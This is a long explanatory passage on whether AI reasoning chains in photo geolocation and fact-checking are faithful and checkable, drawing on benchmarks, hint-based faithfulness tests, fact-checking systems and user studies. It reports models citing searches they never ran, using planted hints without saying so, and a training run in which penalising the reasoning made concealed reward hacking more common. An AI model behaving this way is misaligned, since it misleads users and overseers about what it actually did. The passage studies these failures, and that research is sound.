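precision = average support that the expert's chain gives to each of the model's points

recall = average support that the model's chain gives to each of the expert's points

F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. The judge gave credit only for citing the same kind of evidence in a similar way, not for naming the same country. Its scores correlated fairly well with those of human graders (0.69, where 1 is perfect).

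| Source of the chain | Right country | Match with expert reasoning (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One expert against another | 90% to 97% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.4% | 22.4 |
| Model told the location but not shown the picture | – | 18.1 |

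The last row gives two reference points for the scores. A model that had the location and made up plausible evidence for it scored 18, while two experts who had both studied the picture scored about 57 when compared with each other. GPT-4.1 scored about two-thirds of the way from the first figure to the second. Qwen3-VL-8B scored only about a tenth of the way, so its reasons were hardly better than made-up ones, even though it named the right country nearly two-thirds of the time.

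Among the stronger models, more accurate location guesses did not come with better reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same reasoning score, although Gemini identified the correct country far more often. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower on reasoning than its predecessor. Someone who assumed the listed clues were sound because the location was correct would often be wrong.

The score measures agreement with an expert rather than truth, so a model loses points for a genuine clue that the expert left out. Experts don't match one another more closely because each cites only a few clues. They also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models lacked. But Talreja and colleagues also found clear errors in low-scoring chains. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post as the standard German design when the road was in the Czech Republic. Llama 3.2 cited a blue sky with white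 clouds as consistent with the climate of Victoria, in Australia. For a scene in Ukraine, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a town's name in blurred lettering on a bus stop and added that "A search on Google Maps confirms this exact location", though it had no access to Google Maps or any other tool. The country was right, so a benchmark that checked only the location would have marked this as a success.

Talreja and colleagues also noticed that the models tended to state a conclusion and then support it. In one test, they gave Gemma 3 the same scene at two resolutions. It guessed North Dakota from the sharper image and cited the power lines as typical of rural North America. It guessed Kharkiv, Ukraine, from the lower-resolution image and called the overhead power lines a significant clue. Since the model used power lines to support guesses on both continents, they cannot have done much to help it choose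 between them.

### Testing a chain with planted hints

Asking twice with one thing changed is also the usual way to measure whether a chain of thought is faithful. Researchers put a multiple-choice question to a model, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match, the hint presumably caused the change, and an honest account should mention it:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

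A false caption works much like a hint. When WITNESS told Gemini that a photograph from Kyiv showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini described a fire in Los Angeles. If a chatbot adopts a caption in this way and then cites architecture and vegetation as evidence, its chain doesn't show what decided the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results. In cases where the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking chain was not evidence that the model had disclosed its use of the hint. When Chen and colleagues used training that led models to exploit hints more often for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

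Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights (the numbers that define a trained model). Each model answered 498 academic questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints that had swayed it 39.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% when the hint was a user's suggestion, the case closest to a misleading caption.

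So unfaithfulness varies among language models, and some now report their reasoning fairly faithfully in this kind of test. The exact percentages are less reliable. In related work, Young used three methods to classify acknowledgements in the same 10,276 changed answers, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The most important result for ordinary users is that the models acknowledged the hint far more often in their chains of thought (about 87.5%, by a keyword count) than in their final answers (about 28.6%). The keyword count is more lenient than Young's main measure, so the gap is more informative than either figure. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A more innocent possibility is that they omit it for brevity, as they do most of their reasoning. Either way, a person who reads only the answer will usually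 not learn that the model relied on a hint, even when the model acknowledged it in the chain of thought.

Whether a model reports the help it received may also depend on the kind of help. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that carries over to photographs, a chatbot that copied a correct caption would seldom report doing so.

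Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful chains on ordinary questions too. One sign is a model contradicting itself, for example by saying yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, saying yes again when the rivers are swapped, and giving a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

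Other researchers damage the chain, by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model did not need those steps. Young also describes earlier work on Claude models, which found that how much the written steps mattered varied greatly from task to task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which damage had no effect beyond about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, although a reader may take the final steps for the decisive ones.

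Training models on correct answers alone does not reliably make the steps they report match the steps they took. Chen and colleagues found that it improved faithfulness modestly and then stopped helping. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports a 2026 study in which it lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

### Newer models need the written steps less

Davies and Bearman describe a recent decline in how much outsiders can learn from chains of thought. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra could complete many more tasks without writing a chain of thought. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it found the reasoning still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns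 about its most powerful models.

A model that can work out where a photograph was taken without writing out steps can still write some when a user asks. These steps may well be accurate, but the answer doesn't depend on them, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that they were sound.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five measurements, including how faithful the reasoning is and how easily a person can follow it. None of the three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publishes all five, although at least one of them has reported each measurement. The companies mostly base their figures on private tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat. A news organisation choosing a model for fact-checking therefore has no standard faithfulness score to compare.

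### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

Rewarding models for writing better chains, the obvious remedy, can go wrong, as an accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

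Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

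In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

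A developer who wants a fact-checking system to produce presentable chains might have graders reward links, coordinates and several methods, and mark down a chain that says "I am going by the caption". The system could then raise its score by checking the photograph properly or by leaving out that sentence. Leaving it out is easier, and the result would resemble Copilot's report on the Myanmar picture. The small model in the earlier research on process rewards similarly learned to score well with its step-grader while getting the maths wrong.

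This does not rule out every reward for good steps. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), by Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, mentions a framework for working out when developers can train on the chain of thought without seriously threatening its legibility. For fact-checking, a grader could compare the explanation with the log and reward only the reported searches that took place. Developers could leave the chain of thought ungraded, so that training is less likely to remove the model's admissions from it.

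### When an unfaithful chain is still useful

Faithfulness may matter less than these findings suggest. A proof is valid no matter how the mathematician found it. Similarly, a reader who confirms that the church tower and pharmacy sign in a photograph match one corner in Graz knows where it was taken, even if the chatbot only guessed. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told CJR that a model's reasoning is "very often just a first draft" and is useful because it gives people a place or a clue to verify.

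People's explanations can be unfaithful too. In Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs*, Casapu explains how to locate a picture of a country road. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggests Spain or Portugal. Trees that resemble eucalyptus narrow this down to northern Portugal or Galicia in Spain. The signposts are flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so the road is in Galicia. After thousands of games, Casapu may recognise Galicia at a glance and find the reasons afterwards. Talreja and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' chains do not capture such tacit knowledge. But anyone can compare the signposts in the picture with signposts in both countries.

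The experts' instructions for GeoRC asked for descriptions, such as short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap, followed by the countries that have them, rather than "this is an Austria bollard". A reader can check the description against the picture, and can check which countries have such bollards by looking at other pictures. Given only the label, the reader has to trust the person who applied it.

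The argument works when the steps are claims about the world, the reader can check every one of them, and together they are enough to support the conclusion. "The pharmacy sign is green" is a claim about the world, but "I compared 40 streets" is a claim about what the system did, and only a log can support it. "I found no older copy" is partly a claim about what the system did. The reader can repeat the image search, but until someone does, the statement is evidence only if the system actually searched.

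Even a chain in which every step is true can mislead if the system chose the steps to fit its answer. Suppose a photograph has 20 features to compare with street-level pictures, and each has an independent 30% chance of seeming to match in a wrong town. If an investigator picks three features in advance, the chance that all three seem to match in the wrong town is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If a system compares all 20 and reports only three that match, it will find at least three in the wrong town about 96% of the time. A reader who checks those three will confirm each one and wrongly conclude that the photograph was taken there.

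A reader can guard against this by looking for features that do not match, which takes more work than confirming the listed ones. Nothing left out of a valid mathematical proof can overturn it, but fact-checks nearly always rest on evidence that other evidence could outweigh. A reader therefore needs to know what the system examined and set aside as well as what it reported.

Most readers also can't check some steps, such as identifying the missile in the Minab video, even if the chatbot lists the shape of the wings and tail. They have to rely on the system's record with such identifications or ask a specialist. If the chatbot took the missile's name from a caption and added the description of the wings afterwards, its record on clearly captioned pictures is weak evidence of how well it will do without a caption.

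## How can an AI fact-checker be built so that its steps can be checked?

In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) asked ten professional fact-checkers and investigative journalists on five continents what an AI tool would have to tell them before they could rely on it. Nine talked about being able to repeat a check, nine about verifying the evidence behind it, and eight about knowing where the tool was uncertain.

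Fact-checkers want their own articles to be checkable too. A Polish fact-checker wants readers to be able to open the same website, find the same page and make the same comparison. Another avoids paid tools for detecting AI-generated media because readers could not use them to repeat the work. The fact-checkers wanted software to explain its process in terms a journalist would use. One tool's developers had explained theirs with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. An American journalist welcomed the transparency but thought that no journalist would understand the paper. She suggested that a tool could instead report that it had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and narrowed them down with certain keywords.

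Confidence scores helped less. One participant asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another wanted a score of 70% to come with a reason, for example that the main report was by a scientist with many retracted papers. Participants also contact experts when public sources don't have enough evidence, so a useful tool would detect when evidence is missing and describe what to look for.

Ten people is a small sample, and all the interviews were in English. But the last two interviews produced no new themes, and the demands match the International Fact-Checking Network's requirement that readers be able to replicate a check.

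### Where errors enter

Automated fact-checkers usually work in stages, and each stage can introduce an error that the next passes on. The table uses the caption from Graz, "the whole centre is under water".

| Stage | An error that can enter | The trace it leaves, if the system keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Split the claim | "The whole centre" becomes "the centre" | The parts, next to the original wording |
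| Retrieve evidence | The search misses the fire brigade's log | Search terms, dates and every page opened, including unused ones |
| Judge each passage | A model takes two flooded streets as support for "the whole centre" | The question, the exact passage and the answer |
| Combine the judgements | Three news sites that copied one agency report count as three sources | The calculation, with the origin of each piece of evidence |
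| Store the record | A page changes after the check | A dated copy and its hash |

How a claim is split determines what the rest of the system checks. Kekatos and colleagues give the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025". To check it, someone must first decide which population, period and measure it refers to, and which version of the statistics to use, since agencies revise them. The survey found no accepted test for whether splitting a claim preserves its meaning, and experiments disagree on whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate. But a bad split is easy to notice, because a reader can compare a few short sentences with the original.

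Retrieval errors are harder to find because the output doesn't show which pages the system failed to open. A list of search terms helps, since a person who knows Graz might notice that the system never searched for the fire brigade. Kekatos and colleagues propose that systems also report their coverage, such as having considered every relevant document in a named set of sources up to a given date. A program could check that claim, but no system can establish that it has searched the whole web.

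The choice of sources matters too. The fact-checkers in Warren's study look for court documents, official data and original footage, while automated systems mostly rely on news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) proposes adding a short note about each source's motives and tendencies, which may be hard to discover for people who don't know the source. A note on a tourist office in Graz, for example, might include the office's reason to play down a flood.

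When a system judges a passage or a video, the most useful record points to the specific evidence behind the judgement. One fact-checker asked for timestamps and screenshots of the moments in a video that suggested manipulation, so that readers could look at them too. When the system combines its judgements, it has to keep "refuted" separate from "not found". Kekatos and colleagues note that systems that check claims against a database of facts often treat missing support as evidence that a claim is false.

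### GauntletScore and its ledger

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a commercial fact-checking system built around an evidence ledger. They founded Genstrata, the company that develops and sells the system.

A fast model first classifies the claim and identifies what needs checking. Several AI models from different companies then answer questions about each part of the claim. Hobbs and Hinson call these models readers. Each question is typed, meaning it has a fixed set of possible answers. In the Graz case, a question might be whether the fire brigade's log supports flooding across the whole centre, with the answers "yes", "no" and "not stated". The ledger stores every answer with its reader, source and strength, and a fixed formula combines the answers into a level such as "Confirmed", "Probably true" or "Leans true".

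A record of fixed answers is easier to use than a written explanation because a formula can combine the answers, and a person can answer the same question about the same passage and compare the two answers.

The formula uses likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a reader gives an answer when the claim is true than when it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(answer | claim is true) ÷ P(answer | claim is false)

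odds after two readings = odds before × first ratio × second ratio

GauntletScore starts from even odds, 1 to 1. Hobbs and Hinson do not publish their ratios, so the ones here are illustrative. If a reading favours the claim by 4 to 1, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second, independent reading of 4 to 1 raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both readings rest on the same agency report, the system counts that evidence once and the probability stays at 80%. Without this rule, three copies of the report would raise it to 98%.

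The system also caps each ratio. Without a cap, a reader that was nearly certain might contribute 999 to 1, and it would take five opposing readings of 4 to 1 to bring the odds back to about even. With a cap of 10 to 1, two such readings would tip the odds the other way.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In the published results, averaged across the test's datasets, the first reader accepted 89.1% of supported claims and 33.4% of unsupported ones, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. The second reader's ratio was about 2.6 to 1. If their errors were independent, acceptance by both would raise even odds that a claim is supported to about 7 to 1, but the odds would be lower if both tend to accept the same unsupported claims.

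The checker applies a stricter test to contradictions than to support, counting evidence against a claim only when two readers agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson argue that false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. A third, slower reader examines the claim unless the first two both find it supported with high confidence.

### What the benchmark tested

Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. For each claim, the system has to judge whether an accompanying document supports it. GauntletScore reached a balanced accuracy of 79.51%, against 79.45% for the best published system, a single model named nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore's 95% interval is 78.47% to 80.53%, so the two are statistically tied.

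The third reader alone did about as well as the full system, scoring 79.63% on a sample of 2,992 claims after one question per claim, compared with 80.00% for the full system. The difference was not statistically significant. The full system therefore produced a detailed record without a measurable loss of accuracy, but it has not been shown to give better verdicts than a good single model.

Checking a claim in parts had mixed effects. In a set of news summaries that were mostly right, the system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for its first reader alone. It made many of the extra catches by reading a summary one sentence at a time and finding a single wrong detail. On claims from Wikipedia, though, the system accepted only 71% of supported claims, compared with 88% for the first reader. The system often rejected a fair paraphrase or objected to a trivial missing detail.

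The two-reader rule also involved a trade-off. In the sample, the full system kept 82.5% of supported claims and caught 77.5% of unsupported ones. The third reader alone kept 79.7% and caught 79.5%. An editor who has to review every flagged claim might prefer the full system, while someone screening a report for serious errors might prefer the third reader alone.

Hobbs and Hinson used the ledger to trace every verdict to the stage that decided it, which a list of final verdicts would not have allowed. They found that one rule, which compares numbers in the claim with numbers in the document, had rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. The test contained far more supported claims, so these were 0.47% of the supported claims and 0.45% of the unsupported ones. The rule therefore brought almost no net benefit on a measure that gives both kinds of claim equal weight.

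The test covered only part of the product. The benchmark supplied the document for each claim, so Hobbs and Hinson switched off web retrieval and the weighing of several sources. The results therefore do not show how well GauntletScore finds evidence, and the rule about shared origins had little effect. However, they froze the system before the first test claim, committed to a stopping plan in advance and ran every claim once, which makes it less likely that they picked a favourable result.

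In normal use, customers can download a report that lists the sources for each claim, the passages the system relied on and any readings that a second reader did not confirm. They can use it to inspect a verdict but cannot fully replicate the verdict, because Genstrata keeps the code, prompts, thresholds and names of the readers secret. Outsiders can recalculate the benchmark score from the released labels but cannot rerun the system. Even Genstrata may be unable to repeat a run exactly if a provider retires one of the models, so it plans to train and host its own readers.

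### An audit of AI-written research claims

Evidence from another field suggests that keeping such records makes claims easier to check. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces XCIENTIST, an AI system that reviews literature, proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. It stores the source passages behind an idea, each revision of the design and the tests a conclusion requires.

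The researchers audited claims by XCIENTIST and three other systems, checking whether the cited source supported the idea, whether the code that ran matched the described method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. In an early XCIENTIST design, for example, the plan was to add corrections to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but the code replaced the model, so the resulting score was evidence about a different method.

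Each record in the audit pairs a claim with one of these questions. With a fixed limit on lookups, the auditors could not verify 7.2% of XCIENTIST's records, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% for the other systems. They then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the unverified records.

| System | Records | Unverifiable at first | Later supported | Later found mismatched | Still unresolved |
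|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 26 (7.2%) | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 51 (41.8%) | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 56 (50.5%) | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 65 (58.6%) | 46 | 10 | 9 |

Most of the unverifiable records turned out to have support, so missing evidence did not usually mean that a claim was wrong, but it did hide errors. In the first audit, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist each had confirmed mismatches in about 1% of their records. After the wider search, the figure stayed at about 1% for XCIENTIST but rose to about 8% for EvoScientist.

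These figures are uncertain because human reviewers changed 6 of the 20 automated labels they examined, all to "supported". Wang and colleagues also audited their own system, using three questions that correspond to links XCIENTIST was designed to record. The systems made different claims, and the audit did not test which of XCIENTIST's features helped. The audit's measure, how many claims an auditor can settle with a fixed amount of effort, is still useful for fact-checking systems.

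### What a proof can guarantee

Formal methods offer a stronger kind of record for some steps. These are techniques from logic and computer science whose output, such as a proof, a second program can check. A proof establishes

E ⊢ C

which means that the claim C follows from the evidence E under stated rules. Take the claim about unemployment in Cyprus, and suppose that the rate went from 5.0% in January to 4.5% in December. (These rates are invented.) The relative change is (4.5 − 5.0) ÷ 5.0 = −10%, so the claim follows from the two figures, and anyone can rerun the calculation.

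Checks like this can be very reliable. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, which compares financial claims with company filings and uses a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical or numerical statements can all be true, to check the arithmetic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the other systems tested accepted between 6 and 92. A solver can also locate conflicts between sources. For example, given five incident reports with inconsistent casualty figures and times, it could identify two that cannot both be right.

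But a proof applies to the formula the solver received, and a language model usually has to write that formula. If the model translated "fell by 10%" as "fell by 10 percentage points", the solver would correctly prove that no 10-point fall happened, and the system would wrongly label the claim false. Kekatos and colleagues call the result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it can survive scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. Researchers have measured how often such mistranslations happen in legal reasoning, but the survey found no equivalent study for fact-checking.

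A proof doesn't establish that the evidence is true or complete, either. If somebody forged the fire brigade's log, conclusions that follow logically from it could still be false. A true claim can also mislead. "Streets in Graz were under water" follows from the log, but many readers would imagine a much larger flood than the log describes.

Some methods can certify that no small change to an image's pixels would alter a detector's verdict. That certificate would not cover an old flood photo spread with a new caption, because the deception doesn't change any pixels. It would need to cover the relation between the photo, the claim and the context, which current tools cannot express.

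Formal guarantees also cover components separately. A proof of the arithmetic and a certificate for the image detector do not together guarantee the published verdict, and Kekatos and colleagues found no framework that would combine them. Of the 121 works they reviewed, only four apply formal or similar methods directly to the software that does the checking. For now, formal methods suit narrow steps with clear rules, such as sums, dates and consistency between records.

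### Caulfield's prompts

People without such systems can still ask a chatbot for more than a verdict. Researcher Mike Caulfield has developed prompts for this. The simplest is a follow-up asking for the evidence for and against a claim. Another, in *SIFT for AI*, asks for a table that matches each piece of evidence with its rebuttal and rates its strength.

Caulfield's longer prompt, Deep Background, gives a chatbot such as Claude about 3,500 words of instructions. AACE, an association for computing in education, explains how to use it. After the first answer, the user types "another round" to make the chatbot check its work, "source table" for an overview of the sources, and "context report" for a summary.

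The best evidence for the method is that it led a professional fact-checker to correct an article. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, had stated that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel Prize ceremony. PolitiFact wrote that this appeared to be wrong because the medicine prize had come first in recent years. In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, Caulfield describes asking Deep Background about the claim, which it found to be right. Caulfield opened its link to the 2024 ceremony programme, which seemed to confirm this. A second round suggested that the disagreement arose because the committees announce the medicine prize first, while physics comes first at the ceremony.

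As a final check, Caulfield looked at the order of the awards in a video of the ceremony. PolitiFact confirmed the order with the Nobel Foundation and updated the article. The original mistake changed the claim's meaning by replacing "presented" with "announced". The prompt helped bring up both readings, and the links let Caulfield settle the question without relying on the chatbot.

It is less clear how often the prompts help. *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* reports over a thousand tests of Google's AI Mode, in which almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average. Caulfield graded them with an automatic system he had built himself, and the post gives no scores. For a test, he first explores a difficult claim fully and decides what evidence a good investigation should find. *How structuring AI-assisted search as a "narrated exploration"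 got better answers* reports that he also ran about 200 fact-checking prompts on an update to an earlier tool. This is substantial practical experience, but outsiders would need the test questions and grades to judge the size of the improvement.

A source table can also look more reliable than it is. When Caulfield asked whether the company Bowlero was bad for bowling leagues, the answer included the claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling could bring in about $60,000, more than a league brought in over 36 weeks. Many of the citations were to Reddit, so Caulfield advised tracing the figure before relying on it. The model also writes the table itself, so the table can't replace a log of the model's searches.

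Caulfield calls Deep Background "incredibly solid on text" but "a bit iffy on images". Willison (2025) describes Caulfield asking the for-and-against question about a supposed photo of Shirley Slade, an American pilot in the Second World War. The answer began with the claim that there was compelling evidence on both sides and ended with the firm conclusion that the photo was fake. That was the right direction, since AI Mode had usually identified this misinformation, though it had sometimes accepted it. A longer answer gives users more to check, but asking for both sides does not give a model a reliable way to examine an image.

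Another limit is that Deep Background needs a paid account to run properly. The free version of AI Mode got the Nobel question wrong by mixing up the two orders. A paid version got it right when given only the claim, so part of the improvement may come from the model rather than the prompt.

### A record of answers without reasons

GauntletScore's ledger can show that a model answered "supported" when given a certain passage, but not why. The answer may have come from the model's training data rather than the passage. Hobbs and Hinson cannot rule this out for their test, because the benchmark's labels are public. A critic could therefore object that the ledger only replaces one bare verdict with a series of smaller ones.

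The smaller verdicts are easier to check, however. A reader who wants to know whether the log lists two flooded streets can count them there without knowing how the model reached its answer. A fixed rule then computes the final verdict from the stored answers, so that step is also faithful by construction. Anyone with the rule and the ledger could repeat the calculation, although GauntletScore's customers do not get the rule.

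A complete ledger also makes selective reporting harder, because comparisons that went against the verdict stay in the record. But it covers only comparisons that the system ran as separate, logged questions, so a model can still leave out contrary evidence within a single reading without the ledger showing it.

The reply is weakest when people cannot easily judge the answer themselves, as when a model identifies a missile from a blurred frame. In such cases, developers can test what the answer depends on by changing the evidence. If they edit the log to list twelve streets and the model still answers "two", it is not relying on the passage. They could store the results in the ledger, next to the original reading.

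The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much a model's inner workings matter. Three would accept an explanation that was easy to follow even if it did not match how the tool worked. The journalist who had received the 20-page paper worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". A log would address that worry for the tool's searches and sources.

Several human fact-checkers in the study also struggled to explain how they reached a verdict, and one journalist spoke of instinct. Their published articles leave out many of the false starts. Editors and colleagues therefore check the evidence again before publication. The same journalist once repeated the whole fact-check about seven times as a story went through new drafts.

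## Do people judge AI verdicts better when they can see evidence and steps?

Professional fact-checkers ask for evidence they can open because checking is their job. Most people who ask a chatbot about a claim have less time and practice, and researchers have run experiments to test whether seeing evidence and steps helps them too.

These experiments usually mix right and wrong AI verdicts and record which ones people accept. A group that rejects everything never accepts a wrong verdict, but it cannot tell right from wrong either. A simple measure of that ability is

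gap = share of right verdicts accepted − share of wrong verdicts accepted

The gap is zero for people who accept everything, reject everything or guess, and 100 points for people who make no mistakes.

### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 native English speakers online and had them assess the same eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. The model was right about half of the claims.

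The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's certainty or uncertainty, and the third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the score. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy it took to build. The model labelled this false and explained that the claim came from a distorted quotation. According to the original, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. Participants could open the document and read the quotation.

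Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. In a trial run, the researchers had instead asked whether each claim was true or false, but people often focused on the documents and ignored the AI.

Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 38 points. The type of explanation made no reliable difference. Participants used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5% with neither. The gap was 37 to 39 points in all three groups.

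All but three people opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In the group without a written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups. So explanations partly replaced reading, but they didn't make people measurably worse at rejecting wrong verdicts.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. However, every group had the evidence, so the experiment does not measure what evidence adds. Measuring that would require another group that saw the same verdicts without the documents. A moderate effect of explanations is also possible. If each decision is treated as independent, the difference between 39.5% and 32.1% is compatible with a true difference of about zero to 15 points. The results for wrong verdicts rest on only four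 claims. In addition, people who chose to do more research may have been unsure about the verdict rather than aware that it was wrong.

### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

An older experiment did include people who saw no evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. The claims, half of them true, were based on Wikipedia and written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. The other groups each saw one kind of help as well, which was either ten Wikipedia passages, a GPT-3.5 explanation that included a verdict, both, or two GPT-3.5 arguments, one for the claim and one against. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

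| What people saw | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 points |

Every claim was either true or false, so anyone who was wrong when GPT-3.5 was wrong had given the same answer as GPT-3.5. The gap in the last column follows from this, although some groups never saw GPT-3.5's verdict.

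When GPT-3.5 got a claim wrong, people who read its explanation judged the claim less accurately than people who read only the claim. They often found the explanation convincing, particularly when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Adding the passages to the explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, though the increase could be due to chance. People who read the passages without an explanation scored 54%. Each group made only about 70 judgements on these claims, so all these figures are imprecise.

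This result is less favourable to explanations than that of Warren and colleagues. Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations helped readers notice mistakes by picking out the relevant evidence and relating it to the verdict. But the explanations in the older experiment also cited the passages when people saw both explanations and passages. The older experiment also had people read ten passages, almost 1,900 words per claim, whereas the newer one used two documents and asked people to assess the AI's verdict instead of the claim.

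People spent about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with passages, but their overall accuracy was almost the same (74% and 73%). A person who accepted every GPT-3.5 verdict would have scored 78%, higher than either group.

On these figures, explanations lead to more correct judgements than passages whenever the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If a better model were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would judge correctly about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would accept 65% of the model's mistakes with explanations and 46% with passages. A platform that wants to correct as many false beliefs as possible might reasonably choose explanations, while an editor who needs to catch the model's mistakes would do better with passages.

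Ordinary readers may not benefit from AI fact-checks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier research in which fact-checks written by a language model did not help people tell true headlines from false ones.

### Tests with newer models

GPT-3.5 is very old, and newer models' explanations may be more accurate and more persuasive. Two experiments from 2026 test parts of the earlier result with newer models.

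Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Participants had either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or a language model's explanation of the answer.

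Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more errors. This happened even though the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, instead of justifying it as the researchers had instructed. For complex answers, there were signs that explanations caused more overreliance and that the full article was the safer choice.

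*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) came closer to testing bare verdicts. The researchers gave high school graduates maths and science questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not work out the right answers themselves. The table shows how often each group accepted R1's answers.

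| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| R1's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| A summary of that chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
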